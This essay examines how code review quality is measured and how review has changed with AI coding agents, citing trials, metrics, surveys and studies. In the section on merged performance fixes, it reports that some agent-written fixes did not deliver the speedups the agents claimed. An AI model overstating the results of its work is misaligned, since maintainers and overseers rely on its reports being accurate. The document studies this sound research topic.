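A randomised trial could measure the effect directly. The review tool would randomly assign each change to ordinary review or to a more thorough one, for example with a second reviewer who has time set aside to read it. Researchers would follow every change for perhaps a year and trace each defect to the change that introduced it, without knowing which kind of review that change had received. Random assignment would make the two groups similar in risk, including risks that nobody recorded.

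Such a trial would have to compare changes by the type of review they were assigned, even when a busy reviewer ignored the instruction to be thorough. Otherwise the comparison would again be skewed, because reviewers would probably make the effort for the changes that worried them. For low-risk code, a team could also compare ordinary review with no review, which comes closer to measuring the effect of rubber-stamping.

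A trial that assigns the kind of review after the author has finished the code measures only what reviewers catch. To measure whether authors write more carefully when they expect a thorough review, researchers would have to assign whole teams to one kind of review for several months and tell them in advance.

The main obstacle to a randomised trial is the number of changes it would need. If 4% of changes cause a later defect under ordinary review and thorough review would reduce this to 3%, the usual formula gives about 5,300 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need more if many of the changes came from the same authors. A small team would take years to collect that many, but a large company could do it quickly. Meta's trials of reviewer assignment, which involved thousands of code authors, show that randomising parts of the review process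 is practical.

Companies unwilling to vary the thoroughness of reviews could use chance differences that already exist. In one of the Meta trials, the tool picked a reviewer at random from its top three candidates. Some reviewers habitually read for longer than others, so researchers could compare later defects in changes randomly assigned to slow readers with those in changes assigned to fast ones. The slow readers might also differ in expertise, so the result would be less clear than that of a full trial.

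Reverts would be easier to count than defects traced to the changes that caused them, and Meta has measured reverts for changes it approved automatically. But developers often fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one, so a trial that counted only reverts would miss many of the defects that reviewers let through.

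## Metrics that flag superficial reviews, and their errors

Most teams can't run a randomised trial, but many want to know which of their own approvals to worry about. Hosting platforms store review timestamps, comments and verdicts, and vendors offer to use these records to identify rubber-stamp approvals. For example, minware's *Rubber-Stamp Reviews* recommends looking for approvals within minutes of a pull request opening, repeated "LGTM" comments and a lack of discussion. It also lists reviewers approving code they have not read as a warning sign, although this is the behaviour the other signs are meant to detect.

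Researchers have been more cautious about counting LGTM reviews. Doğan and Tüzün included them in a list of seven bad reviewing habits but did not count them. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, applied the list to 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. They kept only the six habits they could detect in review records, which left out LGTM reviews.

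The usual metrics are based on traces that careful reviewing tends to leave. They miss some superficial reviews that leave the same traces, and wrongly flag some careful reviews that don't.

### Time to approval

The simplest metric compares the time a reviewer had with the time that reading would take:

minimum reading time = lines changed ÷ fastest plausible review rate

An approval is suspicious if it came sooner after the request than the reviewer could have read the change. The minimum reading time is the number of changed lines divided by a maximum reading rate, so the only data needed are the size of the change and the times of the request and approval. The maximum rate should be well above the recommended review rates, or the rule will flag every quick reader. At 1,000 lines an hour, a 250-line change takes at least 15 minutes, so the rule flags an approval after four minutes but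 not one after twenty.

Because the interval includes waiting time, the rule catches only rubber stamps that are given promptly, and it probably misses most of them. It also wrongly flags reviewers who have already gone through the code with its author, and large changes that need little reading, such as a renaming or an automatically generated file. Excluding generated files reduces these false flags. Counting only the lines changed since the reviewer's previous review also does, but it works only if they read the code the first time.

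Zhong and colleagues use almost the same quantity as a measure of success. They divide the days from creation to decision by the thousands of lines changed, and treat lower results as more efficient. By this measure, approving a large pull request unread within a minute of its creation is extremely efficient. A dashboard that rewards fast reviews may therefore reward the same approvals that an alarm flags as too fast.

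### Comments

Teams can count comments per change or adjust for size:

comments per 100 lines = reviewers' comments ÷ lines changed × 100

Both versions depend heavily on the size of the change. One comment on a five-line change gives a score of 20, while 12 comments on a 1,200-line change give a score of 1. A simple count has the opposite bias, because there is more to comment on in a large change. Either version flags reviewers who never write anything, but it also flags reviews of clean changes and reviews held in conversation. minware's "Thorough Review Rate" has the same weakness, since minware treats a low rate as a sign that reviewers aren't leaving meaningful feedback.

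Counting also ignores what the comments say. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested whether the text of comments can reveal inattentive reviewing. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents and who approved more often as they gained experience. If these reviewers were paying less attention, their comments might have become less informative. The researchers measured vocabulary variety, word predictability, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked for something. None of the four measures declined steadily.

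A classifier that used subtler features of the text did slightly better. It predicted whether five consecutive comments by one person came from the later part of that person's comments. Its "later" predictions were right 64% of the time, but always predicting "later" would have been right 55% of the time. It also wrongly labelled about 62% of the early sets as late. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not detect carelessness, because people's comments also change when they move to a different kind of work.

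### Approvals per comment

A reviewer's record over several months should be more informative than a single review. A common summary is:

approval-to-comment ratio = approvals given ÷ comments written

A reviewer with 40 approvals and 10 comments has an approval-to-comment ratio of 4. Calculating the ratio requires matching every review to the right person. A high ratio can flag a reviewer who rarely comments, but the ratio is undefined for a reviewer who has written no comments, the case of most interest. It can also hide careless approvals. A reviewer who writes 30 comments on one change, approves it, and then approves another 29 unread has a ratio of 1, which looks healthy. The share of approvals without comments avoids both problems.

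Both versions are unfair to people who mostly review routine changes. Comparing reviewers only on similar changes would help, but a small team may not have enough similar changes to do this.

### Changes with no requested revision

share without revision = changes approved with no requested revision ÷ changes approved

Counting the revisions that reviewers asked for requires a record of each round of review. On GitHub, a team that counts only formal "request changes" verdicts will miss revisions requested in ordinary comments. Counting every commit made after the pull request was opened gives too high a number, because authors also make corrections on their own initiative.

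A high share of changes that pass without edits may mean that reviewers accept whatever they receive, or that the authors are good or agreed on the design beforehand. Most tasks passed without edits in two of Beller and colleagues' samples, so a high share can be normal. Zhong and colleagues treat more than three rounds of requested changes as a sign of inefficient communication, so a team that urges reviewers to request more revisions may improve one metric while worsening another.

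### Engaged reviewers

The last common metric is the number of people other than the author who took part in a review, which is similar to the participation measures in the defect studies. If an approval counts as taking part, two rubber stamps count as two engaged reviewers. If the reviewer must write something, the metric has the same faults as counting comments. It can find changes on which several people were listed but nobody responded. However, it wrongly flags teams in which one expert reviews each change carefully, and at Google most changes had a single reviewer.

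AI reviewers complicate these metrics. Under Zhong and colleagues' rules, a pull request lacks review only if no person or AI tool other than the author took part, so a project can eliminate this fault by running an AI reviewer on every pull request. But they also flag an author for "review buddies" when the same reviewer, human or AI, handles at least half of the author's pull requests, so running an AI reviewer on every pull request would get every author flagged. Zhong and colleagues found that the mix of human and AI reviewers was an especially strong predictor of review buddies, but this may partly result from how they defined the term.

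### Meta's Eyeball Time

Meta's review tool recorded how long people spent looking at changes, which gave the company better data than most have. Meta used this data to check whether an attempt to speed up reviews was making them superficial.

The attempt began with complaints about slow reviews. Meta measured "Time In Review", the total time a change spends waiting for reviewers, excluding the time its author spends revising it. In early 2021 the median was only a few hours, but the slowest quarter of reviews could take as much as a day. *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022), Meta's paper on the project, combined these records with a staff survey. It found that 84.7% of developers were satisfied with the time their changes spent in review, and that satisfaction was closely associated with how long a person's slowest quarter of changes took. Meta therefore set out to shorten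 those reviews.

When a code change has had no activity for 24 hours, NudgeBot sends a chat message to the reviewers that a model predicts are most likely to respond. One of the model's most important inputs is how much time each reviewer has previously spent on that author's changes.

Meta recognised that reminders might encourage people to approve changes just to clear them. It therefore tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, which it expected to fall if rubber-stamping increased. This was a guardrail metric, used to check that improving one number does not cause harm elsewhere. Rigby and colleagues compare such metrics to the safety measures in medical trials. Another guardrail was the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours, which would fall if people neglected new requests to deal with old ones.

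DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, a newsletter summary of the paper, describes the experiment. Fifteen teams volunteered for a first trial, after which Meta reworded the reminders, grouped them and let people opt out. The main trial lasted 28 days, with about 15,000 developers in the group with reminders and 16,000 in the group without. Instead of randomising individuals, Meta randomised clusters of developers who had often reviewed each other's changes in the previous 90 days. Otherwise, a reminder to one person would often have sped up the changes of a colleague in the comparison group and hidden part of the effect.

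| Measure | Change with reminders | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average Time In Review | −6.8% | 0.049 |
| Changes taking more than three days | −11.9% | 0.004 |
| Time to a reviewer's first action | −9.9% | 0.010 |
| Eyeball Time | No significant change | |
| Share reviewed within 24 hours | No significant change | |

Meta then gave the reminders to all its developers. The evidence that the reminders shortened the longest delays is good, though the fall in average Time In Review was barely statistically significant. The Eyeball Time result makes a large, general switch to instant approvals unlikely.

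A smaller increase in rubber-stamping could have gone unnoticed. Reminders were sent only for changes that had been idle for a day, which were roughly the slowest quarter. If reviewers spent 20% less time on those changes and the same time as before on the rest, average Eyeball Time across all changes would fall by only 5%, assuming each change normally takes equally long to read. That is harder to detect. Comparing the two groups only on changes that had been idle for a day would be a more sensitive test.

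Eyeball Time also has limits that a larger trial would not remove. It adds together all reviewers' time, so one reviewer's long reading can hide another's approval of code they didn't read. Like Google's logs, it measures time on screen, not attention, and it may leave out time spent reading the code in another program. Eye tracking would be more precise. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used it to study how people looked at particular segments of short Python files, but few companies will use it in daily work. Eyeball Time doesn't show whether reviewers found the defects.

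Even an imperfect guardrail is better than none. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial, in 147 code repositories, of the Microsoft reminder system that inspired Meta's. Overdue pull requests were resolved about 60% faster with a reminder than without one. This effect looks much larger than Meta's 6.8% partly because it covers only overdue requests, while Meta's figure is an average over all changes. Developers also rated 73% of the reminders positively. Both results would look just as good if reviewers had approved everything unread. Meta also reported 17% more review actions per day after launching a feature that offers reviewers a new change as soon as they finish one, but that count includes unread approvals too.

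Meta again used reviewing time as a guardrail metric when changing how it recommends reviewers (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026, *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*).

### What public project checks verify

People who depend on open-source software can't measure Eyeball Time, so they rely on automated checks of public records. The best known is Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group sponsored by the Linux Foundation. Scorecard gives a project up to 10 points for each security practice it checks, then takes a weighted average. Code review has a weight of 7.5, the second highest of four levels, according to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022). OpenSSF scans a million projects every week. It warns that the checks are heuristics and produce both false positives and false negatives.

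OpenSSF's code-review check looks at roughly the last 30 commits. According to OpenSSF's documentation, a change passes if it has a recorded approval, or if someone other than the committer merged it, which counts as "implicit review". In an early test on Google's Protocol Buffers project, some of the pull requests that passed had an approval, but for others the tool reported only that it had "found different author and committer". Someone who merges a colleague's change may not have read it.

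According to the documentation, a project loses seven points for a single unreviewed human change and the other three for further ones. A project with 29 carefully reviewed changes and one unreviewed change would therefore score 3, while a project with 30 rubber-stamped changes would score 10. The check also misses real reviews. It failed to recognise FreeBSD's links to its review tool and treated many separate changes as one, according to a bug report on OpenSSF's tracker.

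OpenSSF's check is meant to make it harder for one person, or someone with one stolen account, to insert code alone. OpenSSF doesn't claim that it measures the quality of review, and warns in the documentation that reviewers may overlook malicious code, collude with its author or be the same person using another account. Reviews by AI tools don't count, because they give no assurance that a second person understands the change.

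Other checks have the same limitation. Hipcheck, from the American research organisation MITRE, flags a project by default if more than 5% of its merged pull requests had no approving review. openCode's *Code Review*, a check for projects on a German code-sharing platform, lets maintainers merge without any approval. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) adapted Scorecard's tests to calculate how much of the code in recent updates had passed review. They examined the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four public registries. Only 9% had every examined update fully reviewed, and some of those packages may have had reviewers who read very little.

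OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains that unless new changes cancel earlier approvals, an attacker could get harmless code approved and add something dangerous just before the merge. GitHub can instead require the latest edits to be approved by someone other than the person who made them. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) closed a gap that let changes reach a protected branch without an approved pull request.

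These rules help ensure that the merged code is the code somebody approved, but not that anybody read it. They may even lead to more rubber-stamp approvals when reviewers have to approve the same edits twice.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if a metric is fairly accurate, most of the reviews it flags can be careful ones when rubber stamps are uncommon. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 approvals are rubber stamps, and a rule flags 80% of the rubber stamps and 20% of the careful reviews. The rule would flag 80 rubber stamps and 180 careful reviews, so about 69% of its flags would be wrong.

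| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamps | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Careful reviews | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All approvals | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flags (31%) are correct. Careful reviews outnumber rubber stamps nine to one, so wrongly flagging even a modest share of them produces most of the flags. With the same rule, the share of correct flags would fall to about 8% if only 20 of the 1,000 approvals were rubber stamps, and rise to 50% if 200 were.

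Real metrics may be less accurate than this invented one. The earlier rough estimate from Gön and colleagues' data implies that flagging reviews with no comments would catch about 86% of superficial reviews but also flag 60% of the others, so about a quarter of the flags would be right. A detector with the error rates of Yu and colleagues' text classifier would do worse. If 10% of approvals were rubber stamps, only 14% of its flags would be right.

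Flagging an approval only when two metrics agree can reduce false flags, but the metrics' mistakes are closely related. If the mistakes were unrelated, and each metric had the error rates in the table, the two would jointly flag 64 rubber stamps and 36 careful reviews, so 64% of the flags would be right. In practice, a small, clean change by a trusted author is likely to get a quick approval from one reviewer, with no comments or requested revisions. Every metric based on platform records is liable to flag that approval, so adding more of them will help much less than the calculation suggests.

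### Gaming

Metrics become less accurate once reviewers know that someone is tracking them. The easiest response is a filler comment, which takes seconds to write and can satisfy any rule that counts comments. Reviewers can also request trivial revisions to raise the share of changes for which they request revisions, or wait before approving to meet a minimum reading time.

Reviewers can easily inflate screen time by leaving the change open in a browser tab. Tools can stop counting after some inactivity, but a reviewer may be inactive because they are thinking. Under the ten-minute rule in the Google study, two clicks nine minutes apart could count as nine minutes of reviewing. Meta's developers had little reason to inflate their Eyeball Time in the reminder experiment, which compared groups of thousands and did not rate individuals. Eyeball Time would probably be less reliable if it affected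 promotions.

Some of this is honest. Reviewers who learn that their manager values comments may start mentioning things they would once have let pass.

With AI, convincing comments also take almost no effort to write. Pointing out a subtle fault used to be strong evidence that the reviewer had read the change, but now the reviewer may have copied the comment from a chatbot. Such a comment can be correct and useful to the author, but it doesn't show that the reviewer read anything. Text analysis is unlikely to distinguish these comments from a reviewer's own. Yang and colleagues note that researchers increasingly evaluate automated reviewers by how many of the human reviewers' comments they reproduce, so tools that do well will write much the same comments as people.

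*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) cites a GitHub report that Copilot performs more than one in five code reviews on the platform. Teams can exclude these reviews because they appear under the tool's own name. One project's script, in a copy hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, looks for human reviews by discarding any account that GitHub labels as a bot or whose name ends in "[bot]". This filter misses AI-written reviews posted under a person's name, as can happen at the startup Manji studied, where AI agents draft the team's reviews.

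### Trends, alarms and judging individuals

These metrics are most useful for following a whole team over time, because errors that stay constant don't hide a change. With the error rates in the example:

share of approvals flagged = 20% + 0.6 × share that are rubber stamps

If the flagged share rises from 26% to 32% and the rule's error rates have not changed, the share of rubber stamps has doubled from 10% to 20%. But the flagged share would rise just as much if rubber stamps stayed at 10% and the rule began to flag 27% of careful reviews instead of 20%. This could easily happen if the team started making more routine changes. Teams should therefore compare changes of similar size and type before concluding that reviewers have become careless.

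Salesforce, a business software company, used a trend in review time to identify superficial reviews. Its paper *Scaling Code Reviews* reports that code volume grew by about 30% as developers used AI, and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews were taking longer overall, but the time spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Salesforce concluded that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with these changes. This is plausible, since larger changes should take longer to read. However, the largest changes may also have included more generated or repetitive code that reviewers could reasonably skim. Rereading a sample of them would help decide between these explanations.

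A metric can be useful as an alarm even if most of its flags are wrong, as long as checking them takes little time. In the example, 31% of flagged approvals are rubber stamps, compared with 10% of all approvals, so rereading flagged changes finds about three times as many rubber stamps as rereading the same number at random. At ten minutes each, checking all 260 would take about 43 hours, or roughly half an hour for each rubber stamp found. That is probably too much for an internal dashboard but reasonable for code that handles payments. If the alarm goes off before the merge, the team can request another reviewer without accusing anyone.

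The metrics are not accurate enough to judge individual reviewers. Under the example's rule, a careful reviewer with 50 approvals would get about 10 flags, while someone who rubber-stamped a fifth of their 50 approvals would get about 16. But about 3% of careful reviewers would get 16 or more by chance, so a company that used 16 flags as its cutoff would wrongly suspect about six out of 200 careful reviewers. The real number would probably be higher, because experts who read quickly and people who review mostly routine changes would repeatedly get more false flags than others.

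A few records are suspicious enough to justify a conversation. A reviewer who approves 3,000 lines of new, handwritten code 30 seconds after the request can't have read it in that time. A manager should still begin by asking whether the reviewer had seen the code before the request.

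## How people review code written by AI agents

When people wrote code by hand, 3,000-line changes were rare because they took so long to write. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review kept pace with writing only because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so nobody had to plan for review time. A coding agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. Unless reviewers get more time, they have to read faster, skip some of the code or let changes wait.

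Company records leave little doubt that the volume of code has grown, and many reviewers say they review less thoroughly than they would like. Records of reviews show a mixed picture. Reviews at companies have become longer since agents came into use. Reviews in open-source projects have become faster and less detailed, but this has happened even in projects where no agents submit code.

### How much more there is to read

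The most detailed figures on volume come from Meta. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that in one year the lines of code per change grew by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer's output roughly tripled, and so did the code that colleagues have to read:

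2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1

The two figures may not be exactly comparable, since Meta calculated the first only for "human landed" changes. If the first is an average, a few very large changes could also account for much of the growth.

Before agents, the median developer at Google spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing code. Reading three times as much code at the same speed would take about eight hours, a full working day. To keep to 2.6 hours, a developer would have to speed up from, say, 200 lines an hour to 620. Paulk's estimates from the Personal Software Process imply, very roughly, that this speedup would lower the share of defects found by 7 to 14 percentage points.

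Meta's reviewers have not fully kept up. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, the warning sign Meta had watched for in its experiment with reminders. In some large groups, thousands of changes were waiting for review. Meta published these figures to explain why it built a system that automatically approves low-risk changes, so it had a reason to emphasise the shortage of reviewers.

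Growth at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been faster still. The company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). The second figure may be a peak, since *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May figure. The median developer at Google used to review four changes a week. At that pace, 17,000 changes a day would need more than 21,000 reviewers, assuming a five-day week and one reviewer per change. Few companies employ that many programmers, so at such volumes people must either review many more changes each than Google's developers did or leave much of the code unread.

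Most companies have probably seen less growth than this. According to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, the median pull request at a group of companies grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. That is a rise of 64%, though DX calls it a near doubling. The new median is still well below the 200 lines that Smart Bear recommended, so the typical reviewer's problem is probably the number of changes and the occasional huge one.

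*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe human reviewers can't keep up.

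### Who reviews agent-written changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 agent-written pull requests with 5,574 human-written ones from the same popular GitHub repositories. Using the same repositories matters because projects differ so much. Of all 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the popular repositories they studied, 61% had no recorded review, compared with 29% of those in the repositories used for the comparison.

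| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| *Share of all pull requests* | | |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| *Share of reviewed pull requests* | | |
| AI reviewers only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| People and AI reviewers | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| *Share of human comments* | | |
| Instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

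People took part in reviews of agent-written and human-written code about equally often. The larger difference is that they seldom reviewed agent-written changes without an AI reviewer. AI reviewers were also common on human-written changes, and more than half of the human-written changes that were reviewed had no human reviewer on record.

These figures can't show how common rubber stamps are. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as not reviewed because they could not tell a silent approval from no review at all, so the unreviewed group includes both careful silent approvals and rubber stamps. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

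The comments suggest that people engage differently with agent-written code. About a quarter of human comments on it were "steering", or instructions to the agent, such as to fix a failing check. Excluding these and commands to automated tools, people wrote an average of 1.4 comments on each agent-written change they took part in, about 40% fewer than the 2.4 they wrote on each human-written one.

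But this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers' software classified a comment as steering if it contained an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix" or "update". If a reviewer notices a missing check and tells Copilot to fix it, the comment counts as steering, whereas the same request to a human author counts as review. If all steering comments are counted as review, the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, and the difference shrinks to 18%. The true difference is probably somewhere between the two estimates, since some instructions follow a close reading of the code and others only pass on an error message.

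### Whether the developer is the author or the reviewer

It is unclear whether a developer who reads code they asked an agent to write is reviewing someone else's work or checking their own. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that a study's conclusion can reverse depending on which interpretation it uses.

One study collected the full histories of public GitHub projects that use agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. Projects that had merged agents' work without review apparently became more careful. However, for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

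An invented example with similar numbers shows how the conclusion reverses depending on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. Of 100 agent-written changes, a colleague examines 46, only the developer who requested the code examines 40, and nobody examines 14. Of 100 human-written changes, a colleague examines 65. If the agent is the author, the requesting developer is an independent reviewer, so 86 agent-written changes get independent review, compared with 65 human-written ones. If the agent is a tool, the requesting developer is the author, so only 46 agent-written changes get independent review.

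Whether a developer should count as a reviewer of code they asked an agent to write depends on what the review is for. If they read the code closely, they may well notice coding mistakes, because they didn't write it. They are less likely to notice mistakes in the instructions, which they did write. If the aim is to stop anyone from inserting code alone, the requesting developer doesn't count as a second person.

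Agarwal and colleagues point out that the fall in unreviewed merges seems to contradict the evidence of habituation among individual reviewers. Both could be true. If a project started requiring a review of every agent-written change, its share of unreviewed merges would fall even if reviewers paid less attention to each change.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for explanations by using AI models to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. They concluded that agents can make review better or worse depending on the team's expertise and how it organises reviewing. These findings are hypotheses to test and weak evidence about practice, because people who post about AI may not be typical and AI may have written some of the posts.

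### Longer reviews at companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), the largest study of companies, found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. If reviewers had responded to the extra code mainly by rubber-stamping it, reviews would have become shorter, with fewer comments and fewer requests for changes. The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms and uses records from Jellyfish, a company that analyses engineering teams' work. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the two economists could compare how work changed at firms that had adopted them and at firms that had not yet done so. Developers produced code faster, but the firms' output of software did not rise by as much, which Chen and Stratton attribute to the bottleneck in review.

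The paper's November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

This is good evidence that reviewers at these firms have not stopped looking at the code, but weaker evidence that they are as thorough as before. Longer reviews may be mostly waiting time, and some of the extra comments may come from AI reviewers. Larger changes also get more comments, even when people read them less closely. An average can also rise while rubber stamps become more common, if other reviews become much longer.

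Something like this may have happened at Salesforce, where reviews took longer overall but the time spent on the largest changes levelled off or fell. Its engineers explained that when a careful review seems to take more effort than it's worth, reviewers check only the surface or approve code they don't fully understand. If a reviewer still spends an hour on a large change when it grows from 1,000 lines to 1,500, their reading speed rises from 1,000 lines an hour, already too fast for close reading, to 1,500. But Salesforce gave no figures for the fall in reviewing time, and it described the problem in an article presenting its own review tool.

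Agent-written code also seems to need slightly more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and others of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The reviewers may have found more problems, or the agents may have needed more attempts to fix each one.

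### Shorter reviews in open source

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) found that reviews by 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories became faster, less detailed and more permissive after AI agents began submitting changes there. Reviews by 228 developers in repositories without agent activity changed in the same way, and Awan concludes that the decline reflects wider changes in software development.

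Awan's comparison is a good reason to distrust simple before-and-after studies, including companies' accounts of their own experience. But it doesn't rule out AI as one of the wider changes, because developers in the comparison repositories may have used AI assistants to write code they submitted under their own names.

A few heavy users can also distort the averages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and development. About 80% of changes without signs of AI use were reviewed, and this rate held steady from early 2024 to mid-2026. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor to keep people who submit many changes from dominating the average. Review rates were lowest, at times below 30%, for accounts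 that use automation to submit changes in bulk. Reviewers in these projects therefore seem to treat an ordinary contributor's AI-assisted change much like any other.

The number of comments per 1,000 lines in these repositories has fallen by about half since early 2024, while the median regular contributor now submits 2.8 times as much code. If the total amount of code grew by the same factor, reviewers are writing about 1.4 times as many comments as before. They may be working harder but examining each line less closely.

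### What reviewers say about their own reviews

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a Microsoft study, gives the fullest account of how reviewers think AI has changed code review. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. They asked some respondents how often they had certain experiences compared with before AI-assisted coding.

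| Experience | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

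Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. More than half agreed that they had less patience and focus for reviewing than before. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", and another said that authors in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

These answers are more direct evidence about thoroughness than any comment count, because reviewers know when they have skimmed. But only 9% of the people invited took part, those who dislike the new way of working may have been more likely to answer, and the comparison relies on memory. Also, a review that is less thorough than the reviewer wanted is usually not a rubber stamp.

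Using AI to review code has not solved the problem of volume. In the survey, people who did so were slightly more likely than others to struggle to keep up, probably because people with too much to review turn to AI. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but 46% said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

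In the LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 14% said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The 26% excludes people who were fairly confident, so the result may be less bad than it sounds.

### Trust in plausible code

Reviewers say that they trust agents less than people. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about AI-written and human-written changes. Almost two-thirds (64.9%) had less initial trust in AI-written changes, and 61.1% required more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. (*Who Pays the Review Cost?*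 is by the same researchers and appears to use the same respondents, so its similar findings are not independent support.)

People may not review code the way they say they do. A questionnaire that puts AI-written and human-written changes side by side can lead people to say they treat the two differently. In an experiment by Singh and others, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Telling them that an AI or a person had written it had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. That is worrying if agents make changes larger and harder to follow.

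The clearest evidence that merely plausible code passes review comes from fixes meant to make programs faster, because researchers can run the code and measure the result. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, identified 1,262 such fixes by agents on GitHub and re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover.

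One of the merged fixes they describe shows how this can happen without a rubber-stamp approval. An agent claimed to have made part of a scheduling program 85 times faster. Within about an hour, one maintainer had asked for a stricter limit in the accompanying speed test and another had approved the change. Both had evidently looked at it, but neither reported repeating the measurement.

Maintainers' decisions were more closely related to the agent's record than to the fix itself. They merged about a third of the fixes from agents with little or no track record in the repository and 70% of those from agents with a good one. Qi and colleagues found almost no difference in content between merged and rejected fixes, except that merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed. Trusting a good record may be reasonable, as it is with human colleagues. Qi and colleagues re-ran only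 agents' fixes, so it is unknown whether human-written ones would have done better. With a sample of 30 fixes, the true failure rate could easily be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written changes with 2,275 merged human-written ones in Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is reassuring about the result of the whole process, but it doesn't show that reviewers were careful. Agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are less likely to cause bugs whoever does them.

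### Whether findings about human-written code still apply

Much of the older research should apply to code written by AI agents, because it concerns reviewers' limits. A person who reads quickly or isn't thinking about security will probably miss defects no matter who wrote the code. But older studies of everyday review depend on several assumptions about the code's author that may no longer be true.

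Before agents, reviewers relied heavily on the author understanding the change. They could ask what it meant or agree on the solution beforehand. The data on how this has changed come only from surveys. About half of the Microsoft respondents said authors were more often unable to explain a change than before, and 44% said authors discussed the design with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes.

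When a colleague can't explain the agent's code, the reviewer is in much the same position as the volunteers in the experiments with planted defects, who had no author to ask. This makes those experiments more relevant than they used to be.

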